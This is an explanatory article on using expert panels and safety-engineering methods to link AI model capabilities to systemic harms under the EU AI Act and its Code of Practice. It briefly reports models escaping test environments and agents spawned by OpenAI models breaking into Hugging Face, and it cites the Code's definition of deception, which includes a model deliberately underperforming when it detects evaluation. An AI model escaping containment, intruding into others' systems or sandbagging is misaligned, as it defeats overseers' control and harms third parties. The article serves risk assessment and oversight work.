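# Structured expert deliberation for linking AI model capabilities to systemic harms

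## What is a risk pathway, and why are experts needed to draw one?

A risk pathway is a sequence of steps by which a trait of an AI model could lead to a stated harm. Regulators and AI developers need risk pathways to link the narrow results of model tests, such as the share of programming puzzles a model solves, to the broad harms covered by laws and company safety policies, such as large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a model. Each link requires a claim that a particular trait leads to the harm in particular circumstances, and for the most advanced models there is little experience to support such claims. Structured expert deliberation is the practice of asking a panel of experts about these links by a fixed procedure and recording their answers.

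Suppose a language model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. A criminal group that lacks this skill gains access to the model and uses it to search a program that regional hospitals run. The model finds a flaw and writes code to exploit it. The group breaks into several hospital networks, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom. The hospitals cancel operations, and some patients die as a result. A laboratory can test the model's ability to find flaws, but the rest depends on people and institutions, including whether the group would bother with hospitals, whether the model's provider would notice and close the account, and whether the hospitals kept usable backups. If any step fails, the harm is smaller or does not happen.

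### Hazards, harms and the links between them

Flaw-finding is a *capability*, something the model can do. A *propensity* is what a model tends to do in given circumstances. If the model had attacked the hospitals unasked during another task, a propensity would appear near the start of the pathway, and the pathway might not include a criminal. An *affordance* is what the model's access, tools and setting allow it or its users to do, such as run code or reach the internet. A *link* is one claimed connection in a pathway, such as the one between flaw-finding and cyber offence.

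Risk engineers call the source of a risk a *hazard* and the resulting bad outcome a *harm*. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts an international safety standard's definition of *risk* as the probability that a harm occurs combined with its severity. By this definition, a dangerous capability is a hazard but not yet a risk. A model that writes excellent exploits but runs only on a sealed test machine may pose very little risk.

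*Systemic risk* is a legal term in the European Union's AI Act. It means a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it. Examples in the Act's *Recital 110* include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. According to the recital, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach.

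A panel can stop at a qualitative map, which shows the traits that bear on a harm and the steps in between. Or it can go on to a quantified risk model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product:

risk = (how often someone starts the sequence) × (probability that the whole sequence succeeds) × (size of the harm)

In an invented example, 40 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $10 million in damage. The expected damage is 200 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $20 million a year. This is the *baseline*, the risk when AI gives no significant help. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage becomes $60 million a year, and the *uplift*, the change due to AI, is $40 million. The model might also lead new groups to try, which would raise the number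 of attempts without changing the success rate, and this is a good reason to estimate the factors separately.

Semi-quantitative methods, in which assessors attach scores to verbal categories, fall between the map and the full calculation. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which plots likelihood against impact on a grid. They argue that a risk model needs scenarios to give a complete picture of the risk, and estimates so that a decision-maker can weigh the risk against costs and benefits. They are probably right about decisions to release a model, but a map alone can still be useful. Murray and colleagues point out that it can reveal a bottleneck, meaning a single capability that opens a set of pathways, as well as capabilities that cause concern only in combination.

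### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives them a way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, and adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. The chapter's chairs write in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the final text, that they drafted it assuming there would be about 5 to 15.

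Signatories must always consider four "specified" risks, whatever else they find. The definitions of these risks already contain some traits of models:

| Specified risk | What it covers | Traits and uses in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials | Lower barriers for malicious actors, or greater impact, in design, acquisition, release and use |
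| Loss of control | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Misalignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking, autonomous creation of AI |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Automated discovery of vulnerabilities, generation of exploits, operational use, scaling of attacks |
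| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Persuasion, deception, personalised targeting |

An appendix to the chapter lists possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills, long-horizon planning, and control of physical systems. The propensities include discriminatory bias, "lawlessness", and collusion with other AI systems. The third group includes affordances, such as access to tools and the level of human oversight, and facts about the world outside the model, such as the number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders.

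The chapter does not map these 37 sources to the four risks. Some links are obvious from the wording (offensive cyber capabilities contribute to cyber offence), and the definition of loss of control supplies several more, but most of the 148 possible pairs remain open. Long-horizon planning could plausibly contribute to all four risks. A tendency to hallucinate is harder to place, since it could cause an accident but could also lower risk by misleading a novice who is trying to make a weapon. The glossary also allows for sources that act only "in combination with other factors", and even a complete table of pairs would miss those combinations.

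Signatories have to fill this gap themselves. To identify risks beyond the specified four, they work from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk they identify, they develop scenarios, in whatever number and detail is "appropriate". They then do systemic risk modelling, which the glossary defines as an orderly process for "specifying pathways" by which the risk could arise. Under the Code, estimating the risk's probability and severity is a separate duty, whereas Touzet and colleagues count it as part of risk modelling. Signatories may give the estimate in numbers or in a word such as "moderate".

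The chapter mentions expert panels as a method once, among eight examples of how a signatory might gather information that does not depend on a particular model. The other examples include literature reviews and web searches. Signatories do not have to convene a panel, and there are no rules for running one. The modelling methods must be "at least state-of-the-art", an awkward standard for a practice that Touzet and colleagues describe as still in its infancy.

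The choice of scenarios nevertheless has large consequences. When signatories test a model, they must draw out its abilities at least as well as the misuse actors in the relevant scenario could, so a scenario about amateurs permits a weaker test than one about professionals. A provider can also skip parts of the process for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one if, among other conditions, it foresees no materially different scenario. To decide whether any of the four specified risks is acceptable, signatories define measurable tiers based on capabilities, and may add propensities or risk estimates. A capability tier protects people only if the link between the capability and the harm is sound.

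GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argues that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risk, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that outsiders can hardly compare the results. This was foreseeable, because two providers who sign the Code can draw different pathways, run different tests and both report that they have followed it.

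Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's obligations on these providers. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its first formal move came in late August, when the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, sent requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq's list of topics does not include risk modelling, though "safety" may well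 cover it. If the documents a provider hands over are insufficient, the Commission can then evaluate the model itself.

In early November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the office was still analysing the replies to its first requests and that formal investigations were possible. By late November civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

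### Why data cannot supply the links

The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one catastrophic event in about 114,000 aircraft-years. Engineers can argue for such a figure because people designed the aircraft part by part and know what each part does. Developers of advanced AI instead fit a model's internal structure to data by optimisation, and Touzet and colleagues conclude that its behaviour is fundamentally less predictable than that of a traditionally engineered system. Developers therefore have no part-by-part design from which anyone could derive the risk pathway.

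Nor can anyone yet work it out from past harms. Murray and colleagues find little data on past harms that can be tied directly to AI, which they say makes risk models hard to validate. They treat biological weapons as a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. But most would-be attackers in those years had no capable model to help them, so the limit is weak evidence about the years ahead. There are no recorded cases of large-scale loss of control.

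Cyber offence has the best data. Murray and colleagues cite one analysis of AI-assisted attacks that draws on more than 12,000 real incidents. Part of the loss-of-control problem is also no longer speculative, because in 2026 two OpenAI models under test generated more than 700 autonomous agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone drawing a pathway from autonomy and weak containment to a breach of another company's systems can now cite a real case, but they cannot tell from one case how often the sequence would recur or what a later model with different safeguards would do. Records of such incidents are also incomplete. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had no overall view of the incidents, had learned of some from the press, and believed that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

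Model tests are plentiful by comparison, but Touzet and colleagues argue that capability scores are only inputs to a risk model, because they leave out how attackers behave, whom they target and by what route the harm occurs. A single benchmark score may also reflect several capabilities at once, and Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) add in *Bench-2-CoP* that the established benchmarks were not designed to measure systemic risk. The Code requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that the results must be a fair proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Better tests would help only up to a point, since a flaw-finding test could meet that standard and still provide no information about hospital backups.

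A police investigator knows how ransom gangs pick their victims, a hospital's IT manager knows how long it takes to recover from backups, and a model evaluator knows how far a test score tends to carry over to messy real systems. None of them knows the whole pathway, but each can judge a part of it. The nuclear power industry also elicits probabilities from experts because it lacks historical data, and Murray and colleagues cite that practice to justify their approach.

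A company that ties its safeguards to a certain capability score has already judged that lower scores are tolerable, whether or not it consulted experts or wrote down its reasoning. An explicit pathway at least lets critics identify the link that looks wrong. Putting numbers on the pathway makes mistakes easier to detect. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and yearly losses stay flat, reviewers can look for the error. A sceptic may still object that experts' estimates are guesses and that a formal procedure gives them authority they have not earned. This objection is serious and may be decisive for some pathways. A harder problem is finding suitable people, since few experts know both AI and a particular field of harm.

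### What makes a deliberation structured

An informal meeting can bring together the right people and still fail to use what they know. If the most senior person speaks early, the others may adjust their views to match. The discussion may drift from what the model can do to what the company should do, and the summary written afterwards may report a consensus that some participants would dispute.

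An opinion survey avoids some of this, because everybody answers the same questions alone. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures against systemic risk. Outside audits and risk assessments before deployment stood out as measures the experts perceived as effective, as did incident reporting. But a rating does not show which step of which pathway an audit would interrupt. Two experts may give the same rating with different pathways in mind, and they will not find out unless they hear each other's reasons.

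In a structured deliberation, experts answer independently, as in a survey, but also exchange reasons. The organisers fix the terms, the questions and the rule for combining answers beforehand. Each expert answers alone, sees how the others answered and why, and may then revise in private. The organisers then combine the answers into a group result and record the disagreements. The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol are two established versions. Touzet and colleagues also want organisers to calibrate the experts, by checking how well their stated confidence matches how often they are right, and to report uncertainty openly. For this reason, Murray and colleagues collect a most likely value and a range for each step, rather than a single number.

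Much of the organisers' work is wording the questions. Nearly everyone is likely to say yes to "Could this model help criminals attack hospitals?", but for different reasons that they don't state. If the panel is drawing a map, the organisers need to ask whether flaw-finding contributes to such an attack, through which steps, and what else would have to be true. For a quantified model, they might ask how many of 100 attempts by groups of a given size on hospitals of a given type would get into the network without the model, and how many would with it.

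## What does a published expert mapping look like, and how much depends on a single link?

In August 2025, Prandi and colleagues published *Bench-2-CoP*, which includes a complete but bare map from traits of AI models to the Code's four specified risks. They wanted to know how far the benchmarks that developers usually report bear on those risks. The Code does not list which traits matter for which risk, so they wrote their own list. They also published the number of test questions behind each trait, so anyone who doubts a link can remove it and recalculate.

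### Counting the questions

The team took six benchmarks that often appear in developers' public reports, with 194,955 questions in all. MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, supplies 59% of them. Another 30% come from BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when a question is ambiguous. The other four are BBH (23 tasks on which earlier models did badly), CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard questions written by specialists).

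The team next had to identify which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities each question tests. Researchers with backgrounds in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, including at least 30 from every benchmark. They worked independently and could give a question several labels. A fifth of the questions went to more than one researcher so that the team could check agreement, and the researchers settled disagreements by discussion.

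The team then tried three language models as judges for the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human labels, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and the team then used it to label the whole collection.

Gemini labeled 104,640 questions, more than half of the total, as testing "tendency to hallucinate". It labeled 56,249 for discriminatory bias and 36,258 for lack of performance reliability. All 13 capabilities together received only 11,696 labels, 9,502 of them for processing multiple modalities, such as text and images. No question received a label for five traits: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automating AI research, colluding with other AI systems, and mis-coordination or conflict with them. Because MMLU is so large, the team also calculated each trait's share within each benchmark and averaged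 the six results. Hallucination still came first, at 61.6%, followed by lack of reliability at 31.2%.

The hand-labelled sample is a weaker check on the rare traits. Gemini found only 31 questions on offensive cyber skills in the whole collection. At that rate, a sample of 597 would contain 0.1 such questions on average, so it can hardly have tested whether Gemini recognises them. Across all capabilities, Gemini missed about a quarter of the human labels. Prandi and colleagues answer that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to matter. This is believable for collections made up mostly of exam and stereotype questions, since a few missed items on self-replication would not make MMLU a test of it.

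### The links

The team's experts then discussed how combinations of capabilities and propensities could lead to each of the four harms. The result was this map:

| Specified risk | Linked traits, with the number of questions labelled for each | Total | Published coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Hallucination 104,640; discriminatory bias 56,249; multiple modalities 9,502; misalignment with human intent 813; manipulation, persuasion or deception 642 | 171,846 | 88.2% |
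| CBRN | Tendency to deploy capabilities harmfully 1,857; lawlessness 1,353; adaptive learning 169; CBRN capabilities 17 | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | Lawlessness 1,353; tool use 191; offensive cyber capabilities 31; power-seeking 15; autonomy 5 | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | Misalignment with human intent 813; power-seeking 15; self-reasoning 11; autonomy 5; evading oversight 0; self-replication 0; automating AI research 0 | 844 | 0.4% |

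Coverage is the total divided by 194,955. (For manipulation the division gives 88.1%, a trivial difference from the printed figure.)

The kappas do not validate this table. A kappa of 0.82 is evidence that Gemini recognises a question about hallucination much as the human annotators did, not that hallucination leads to harmful manipulation. That link comes from the experts' discussion alone, and the table omits the steps they imagined between the trait and the harm.

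The map uses 21 of the 88 possible pairs of trait and risk. Five traits have no link to any risk: long-horizon planning, control of physical systems, lack of performance reliability, collusion, and mis-coordination. Omitting planning is surprising, because a model that evades human control for any length of time presumably has to plan. Omitting collusion looks worse in hindsight, because hundreds of AI agents together broke into Hugging Face a year after the team drew its map. The experts may have had good reasons for leaving these traits out, but without the steps behind the map, a reader cannot tell whether they rejected a link or never discussed it.

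The list of traits does not quite match the final Code either. The chapter that the European Commission published in July 2025 adds an entry for capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights. It also has one more propensity, because it splits misalignment into misalignment with human intent and with human values. Its definition of loss of control also names deception, which the map links only to manipulation. In the Code's glossary, deception includes a model detecting that it is being evaluated and deliberately doing worse. This kind of deception seems to belong at least as much to loss of control as to manipulation.

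### Changing one link at a time

The published counts are enough to work out what happens to the coverage figures when a panel adds or removes a link:

| Change to the map | Questions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful manipulation**, as published | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Remove hallucination | 67,206 | 34.5% |
| Remove bias as well | 10,957 | 5.6% |
| Remove multiple modalities as well | 1,455 | 0.7% |
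| **Loss of control**, as published | 844 | 0.4% |
| Remove misalignment | 31 | 0.02% |
| Add manipulation, persuasion or deception | 1,486 | 0.8% |
| Add long-horizon planning | 1,695 | 0.9% |
| Add lack of performance reliability | 37,102 | 19.0% |

If a panel rejected three links, manipulation would go from being by far the best-covered risk to having less coverage than CBRN or cyber offence.

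Reasonable experts could accept all three links to harmful manipulation (from hallucination, bias and multimodality) or none. The Code's description of hallucination includes producing misinformation and obscuring sources, and a model that produces falsehoods in bulk could mislead a lot of people. But the Code's definition of harmful manipulation requires the distortion to be *strategic*. A model that invents a court case isn't acting strategically, although someone using it might be. The bias link has some support in the text too, since the definition mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. Multimodality matters if the harm involves fake video.

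Even an expert who accepts the links has reason to doubt the 88.2%. MMLU accounts for 88,648 of the hallucination labels, and there a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues concede that this confuses ignorance with invention. TruthfulQA, which they regard as the most rigorous test of hallucination among the six, adds only 738. They also call the multimodality count misleading, because most of the questions describe a diagram in words and contain no image. Yet they conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure risks from misinformation and stereotypes. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) describes the evaluation of harmful manipulation as at an early stage, a view that fits the 0.7% better than the 88.2%.

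The figure for loss of control is probably too high as well. Misalignment accounts for 813 of the 844 questions, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model can describe Kant's ethics correctly and still resist being shut down. The last row of the table, however, could lead to a much higher figure. Since the Code counts being unable to direct a model reliably as loss of control, a panel member could argue that unreliable performance contributes to it. This is a weak argument, because an unreliable model does not necessarily resist anyone. But if the panel accepted it, coverage would rise more than fortyfold without any new tests.

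These sums can count a question twice. Gemini assigned about 213,000 labels to 194,955 questions, so a question labelled for both hallucination and bias appears twice in the manipulation total. The counts for each benchmark imply that between about 80% and 89% of distinct questions have at least one trait linked to manipulation. Adding planning to loss of control still nearly doubles the number of distinct questions linked to it. Most planning questions come from BBH and HLE, while nearly all misalignment questions come from MMLU, so at most 76 questions could overlap. Some counts differ slightly between the paper's tables (hallucination has 104,640 questions in one and 106,680 in another), but not by enough to change these results.

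A more basic problem is that the coverage figure adds up questions that each test a single trait, while the experts considered how traits *combine* to produce a harm. If a cyberattack requires offensive skills, tool use and autonomy together, that pathway is tested only as well as its least-tested trait, autonomy, which has five questions. The 1,353 questions on lawlessness, 85% of the cyber total, don't compensate for that shortage.

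Prandi and colleagues needed a map to calculate a figure for each risk, as they point out, but that does not justify their choice of this particular map. Their strongest result, that five traits have no questions, does not depend on the map, because Gemini counted the questions for each trait separately from the links. That finding covers only six public benchmarks, and the team acknowledges that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations.

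### A map with harms in the middle

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, mapped 19 public benchmarks to the same four risks. The co-authors themselves linked each benchmark to harms, using the MIT Risk Repository, a database of AI risks, and then linked the harms to the four risks. For the published version, they kept only the benchmarks they judged to provide the clearest evidence. They do not present the map as definitive, and they say reasonable experts may disagree with it.

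The middle layer of harms splits the link between a test and a risk into two claims, which a critic can dispute separately. For example, one of the team's tests measures how far a model agrees with statements from a mid-century scale of authoritarian personality. A critic might accept that the test detects authoritarian leanings but deny that such leanings amount to harmful manipulation. If the map went straight from test to risk, the critic could only reject the whole link. However, the layer does not supply a full risk pathway, because it contains no attackers, victims or safeguards. The dashboard also leaves out the harms when a user expands a risk, showing only its benchmarks. The team has released the mappings along with the code, so others can revise them.

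The dashboard also differs in purpose from *Bench-2-CoP*, which counted questions. Emmerson and colleagues put 1,188 questions to 18 models and graded the answers. They first asked each question as published, but left that result out of the score in case the model had seen the question in training. They then reworded the question in several ways and placed it in an invented workplace setting, with documents and a conversation history. Users can view the average over these versions or each question's worst result. Switching from the average to the worst result lowers the models' scores by 15 to 37 points out of 100.

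A single link can matter a great deal here too. The published scores are consistent with averaging the tests within each risk, then averaging the four risks. Manipulation has eleven tests, so each contributes about 2% of a company's overall score. Loss of control has only one test, which determines a quarter of the overall score. It uses forced-choice questions to measure a model's preference for power or survival and for siding with other AI systems against people. If a panel decided that a model's stated preferences are poor evidence of how it would behave, the dashboard would have no usable test for loss of control.

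For CBRN, the team shows WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but leaves it out of the score. The two tests included in the score measure whether a model complies with dangerous requests. Anthropic's models score 85.7 on CBRN in the worst-case view, but would score 59.8 if WMDP were included with equal weight. The team excludes such "diagnostic" tests because, it says, they do not reflect the risk being measured. That is plainly right for another diagnostic test, which checks whether a model refuses legitimate security questions. It is less clear for WMDP, because the Code lists CBRN capabilities among the sources of systemic risk.

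Users can bring capability back in with a slider, which combines the safety score *s* with a general capability score *c*:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The weight *w* runs from 0, where only the model's behaviour counts, to 1, where only its capability counts. With *s* at 80, *c* at 50 and *w* at one half, the score is about 63. But *c* is the same for all four risks because it comes from a general intelligence index, so adjusting *w* cannot separate a model that knows a lot about pathogens from one that is good at software.

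Projects can also categorize similar tests differently. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) includes an index from earlier in the year that gave models separate scores for human rights, endorsement of democracy, historical accuracy and avoiding social harm. The September dashboard, hosted by the same group, places similar tests under harmful manipulation. Six of the eleven tests in that category concern political leanings or human rights. Without those six, Anthropic's worst-case score for manipulation would rise from 59.8 to 66.4, while Mistral's would fall from 26.7 to 17.4.

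As in *Bench-2-CoP*, the agreement statistics don't measure agreement on the links. Two language models graded the answers, and on a sample of 95 or fewer, their kappas with human graders were 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.82 between two humans. A human rater compared 96 rewritten questions with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% did for manipulation. Rewriting a question can therefore break the link between the benchmark and the harm even if the panel drew that link correctly. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

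Both projects end up with the most material on manipulation and the least on loss of control. In one, this pattern comes largely from wrong answers to exam questions, and in the other from the team's choice of tests, so it doesn't show that two panels agreed about the links. The two maps share only the four risks. Prandi and colleagues start from traits, Emmerson and colleagues start from whole benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks on the dashboard is among the six in the earlier study. There is therefore no shared link that one team accepted and the other rejected. Comparing their judgments would require asking both teams about the same pairs of traits and risks.

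## How does a panel break a harm down into steps?

Neither of those maps contains the steps between a trait and a harm. To map those steps, a panel can use methods that safety engineers developed for nuclear plants, aircraft and other systems where accidents are rare but severe. Fault trees work backward from a harm, and event trees work forward from an event. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a panel can look for unsafe interactions between people and machines, including those that occur when each is working as intended.

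The differences are easy to see in a welfare office. Caseworkers in one Dutch city use a program called Avola to help decide whether residents qualify for benefits. Avola is far simpler than a language model. It applies rules taken from the written law and checked by legal experts, and the caseworker makes the final decision. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the program and its entry in the city's public register of algorithms in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*. Suppose a panel wants to know how this city could refuse benefits to an eligible resident and never correct the mistake.

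### Backward from the harm

In a fault tree, the panel puts the harm at the top and asks what must go wrong to produce it. It then asks the same about each cause, until it reaches failures that it can judge directly. AND means that all the causes below must occur, and OR means that any one of them is enough. A small tree for the welfare office might look like this:

- The city refuses an eligible resident AND the refusal stands.
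  - The city refuses the resident if:
    - the tool wrongly recommends refusal (because of an out-of-date income record OR a wrongly coded rule) AND the caseworker accepts the recommendation, OR
    - the caseworker wrongly overrules a correct recommendation.
  - The refusal stands if:
    - the resident does not appeal, OR
    - the appeal fails.

Engineers then look for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm. This tree has six. One combines a wrongly coded rule, a caseworker who accepts the result and a resident who does not appeal. All six include a missing or failed appeal, so a better appeals process would help whatever caused the refusal. Touzet and colleagues suggest that risk modellers estimate and mitigate minimal cut sets first.

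The panel has to describe the harm exactly before it starts, and it will find only the causes of that harm. If nobody thinks of late payment as a harm, the tree will not cover it. The panel can also easily treat failures as unrelated when they share a cause. For example, an overworked office may both accept bad recommendations and handle appeals badly.

### Forward from an event

To build an event tree, the panel picks an initiating event and then asks whether each later safeguard works. Suppose the city raises the income limit for benefits but the tool still applies the old one, and 1,000 eligible residents fall between the two limits. Caseworkers notice the error in 60% of the cases. Of the residents they refuse, a quarter appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed.

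| Outcome | Residents |
|---|---|
| The caseworker notices, and the resident gets benefits on time | 600 |
| The resident appeals and wins, and gets benefits late | 80 |
| The resident appeals and loses | 20 |
| The resident never appeals | 300 |

The refusal stands for 320 people, and most of them never appealed. The event tree also shows the 80 late payments, which the fault tree left out. However, this tree covers only one initiating event, and the panel would need another tree for out-of-date income records. The yes-or-no branches are crude too, since a caseworker with doubts might only delay the decision.

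Touzet and colleagues note that analysts often combine the two methods, using an event tree to lay out the sequence of events and fault trees to work out why each safeguard might fail. A *bow-tie* diagram puts a single critical event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. In their AI example, the critical event is humans losing effective control of a powerful AI agent.

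### When every part works

STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control by the people, software and institutions that direct a process and receive feedback about it. The panel names the losses it wants to prevent and draws a diagram of who directs whom and what feedback they get. The panel then asks whether each decision or instruction in the diagram could lead to a loss if it came in the wrong circumstances, came too late, ended too soon or never came. Finally, the panel works out how each case that could lead to a loss might come about.

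In the welfare office, the tool might have no field for a resident's unusual family situation. The tool applies its rules correctly and recommends refusal, and the caseworker follows the office's procedure and accepts the recommendation. No part has failed, so a panel looking for failures could easily miss this case. With an STPA diagram, the panel might also notice that nobody tells the tool's owner when residents win their appeals, so the same mistake could continue for years.

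De Troya and colleagues applied STPA to the real system. Eight people from the city's staff, civil society organisations and municipal ombudsmen's offices took part in the study, which included workshops where participants mapped the system. The analysis identified hazards including wrongful denial of benefits, worsening system performance, and residents' inability to contest wrong decisions. De Troya and colleagues say they could not have seen these hazards from the public register alone. That is believable, but a register entry is a weak comparison, and the same eight people might have found the hazards with a fault tree. No one from the company that built the tool took part, and the study relied on ombudsmen and civil society groups to represent residents.

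STPA requires people who know the organisation at several levels, from the software to the complaints desk. If they leave someone out of the diagram, they will also miss that person's unsafe actions. STPA does not produce likelihoods, so a panel that wants them has to turn the results into a tree or another model.

### Adapting the methods to AI

All three methods start from a harm, an event or a system that the panel has already chosen. A general-purpose model has so many candidates that choosing among them is a large part of the work. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a spreadsheet workbook that takes assessors through the possibilities in order. Probabilistic risk assessment, common in nuclear power and aerospace, estimates how likely and how severe accidents are from the sequences of events that lead to them.

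The hazard taxonomy has four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge (such as biology or cybersecurity), affordances, and impact domains, which are the areas of life where harm occurs. Below these are four finer levels, down to individual hazards. Assessors also add hazards specific to the system. Propensities have no separate category, so assessors have to consider them under the other four.

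Assessors imagine each listed aspect at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask which harms become possible. They consider harms from a model succeeding at something unwanted and from a model failing at something useful. In more thorough versions, they also consider pairs of aspects, such as a reasoning skill combined with specialist knowledge.

Assessors then draw a pathway, forward from the trait or backward from the harm. Between its steps they can apply *propagation operators*, which are named ways a risk spreads or changes. In one of the paper's examples, a diagnostic system is biased against a group of patients (*skew*). Small harms add up (*accrual*), other healthcare providers adopt similar models with the same bias (*correlation*), and doctors adapt their practice to the systems (*entrainment*), until public health suffers. The list could well help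 a panel include steps it would otherwise skip. But naming an effect does not establish how strong it is, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors will usually have to rely on expert judgment for the societal steps.

Assessors rate each scenario on six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine levels of likelihood. The highest likelihood band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. The broad bands are meant to avoid false precision. To choose a band, assessors break the scenario into conditional steps, as in this simplified example from the paper:

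P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the three values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, the scenario has a probability of 0.004, or one in 250. This version of the formula applies only to misuse. When an old income record leads to a refusal, nobody has misused the welfare tool, so a panel would need a different middle term.

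For each group of aspects, the workbook reports the highest risk level among all the scenarios. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest estimate. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious scenario. It also means that adding scenarios can raise the result but never lower it, so two systems are comparable only if both panels searched for scenarios about equally hard. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately prefer breadth to depth, and Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios potentially overwhelming.

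A panel can also characterise a risk before drawing its pathway. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause harm
- **Competency:** whether the model succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- **Entity:** whether humans, AI or both cause the harm
- **Polarity:** whether one agent or several are involved
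- **Linearity:** whether causes lead to effects in a line or through feedback and cascades
- **Reach:** whether the harm extends to people outside the activity
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

Chin rates six risks: CBRN, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict. For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of one example. The ratings help to identify general countermeasures, such as identity checks on customers when the harm is intentional, while the flowchart helps to find measures for a particular step.

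Chin admits that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and so are some of the ratings. Chin rates gradual loss of control as "variable" on competency and order in the text, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Chin also rates CBRN risk as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity, which is hard to reconcile with a pandemic. A panel would have to define the dimensions more precisely before it could expect two members to give the same rating.

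### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, starts with a large set of possible misuse scenarios and removes most of them. In its general method, Murray and colleagues describe each scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). For cyber offence, they take all three from existing lists. The actors fall into five levels, from hobbyists (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). The targets are sectors of critical infrastructure, such as healthcare and energy, and the vectors come from an analysis of real incidents. This gives 560 possible combinations, which is consistent with five actors, seven vectors and the 16 sectors on the US government's list.

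Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put the method into practice. They grouped the sectors into four kinds of target. They also replaced vectors that cover only one stage of an attack, such as phishing, with fuller sequences. Four principles then reduced the combinations to a manageable number:

- **Historical prevalence:** they favoured scenarios that have been common in the past.
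- **Realism:** they removed implausible scenarios, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Expected uplift:** they kept a scenario only if they expected AI to make attacks noticeably more successful or more numerous, or to bring better-defended targets within reach.
- **Duplicates:** they removed scenarios that were very similar to others.

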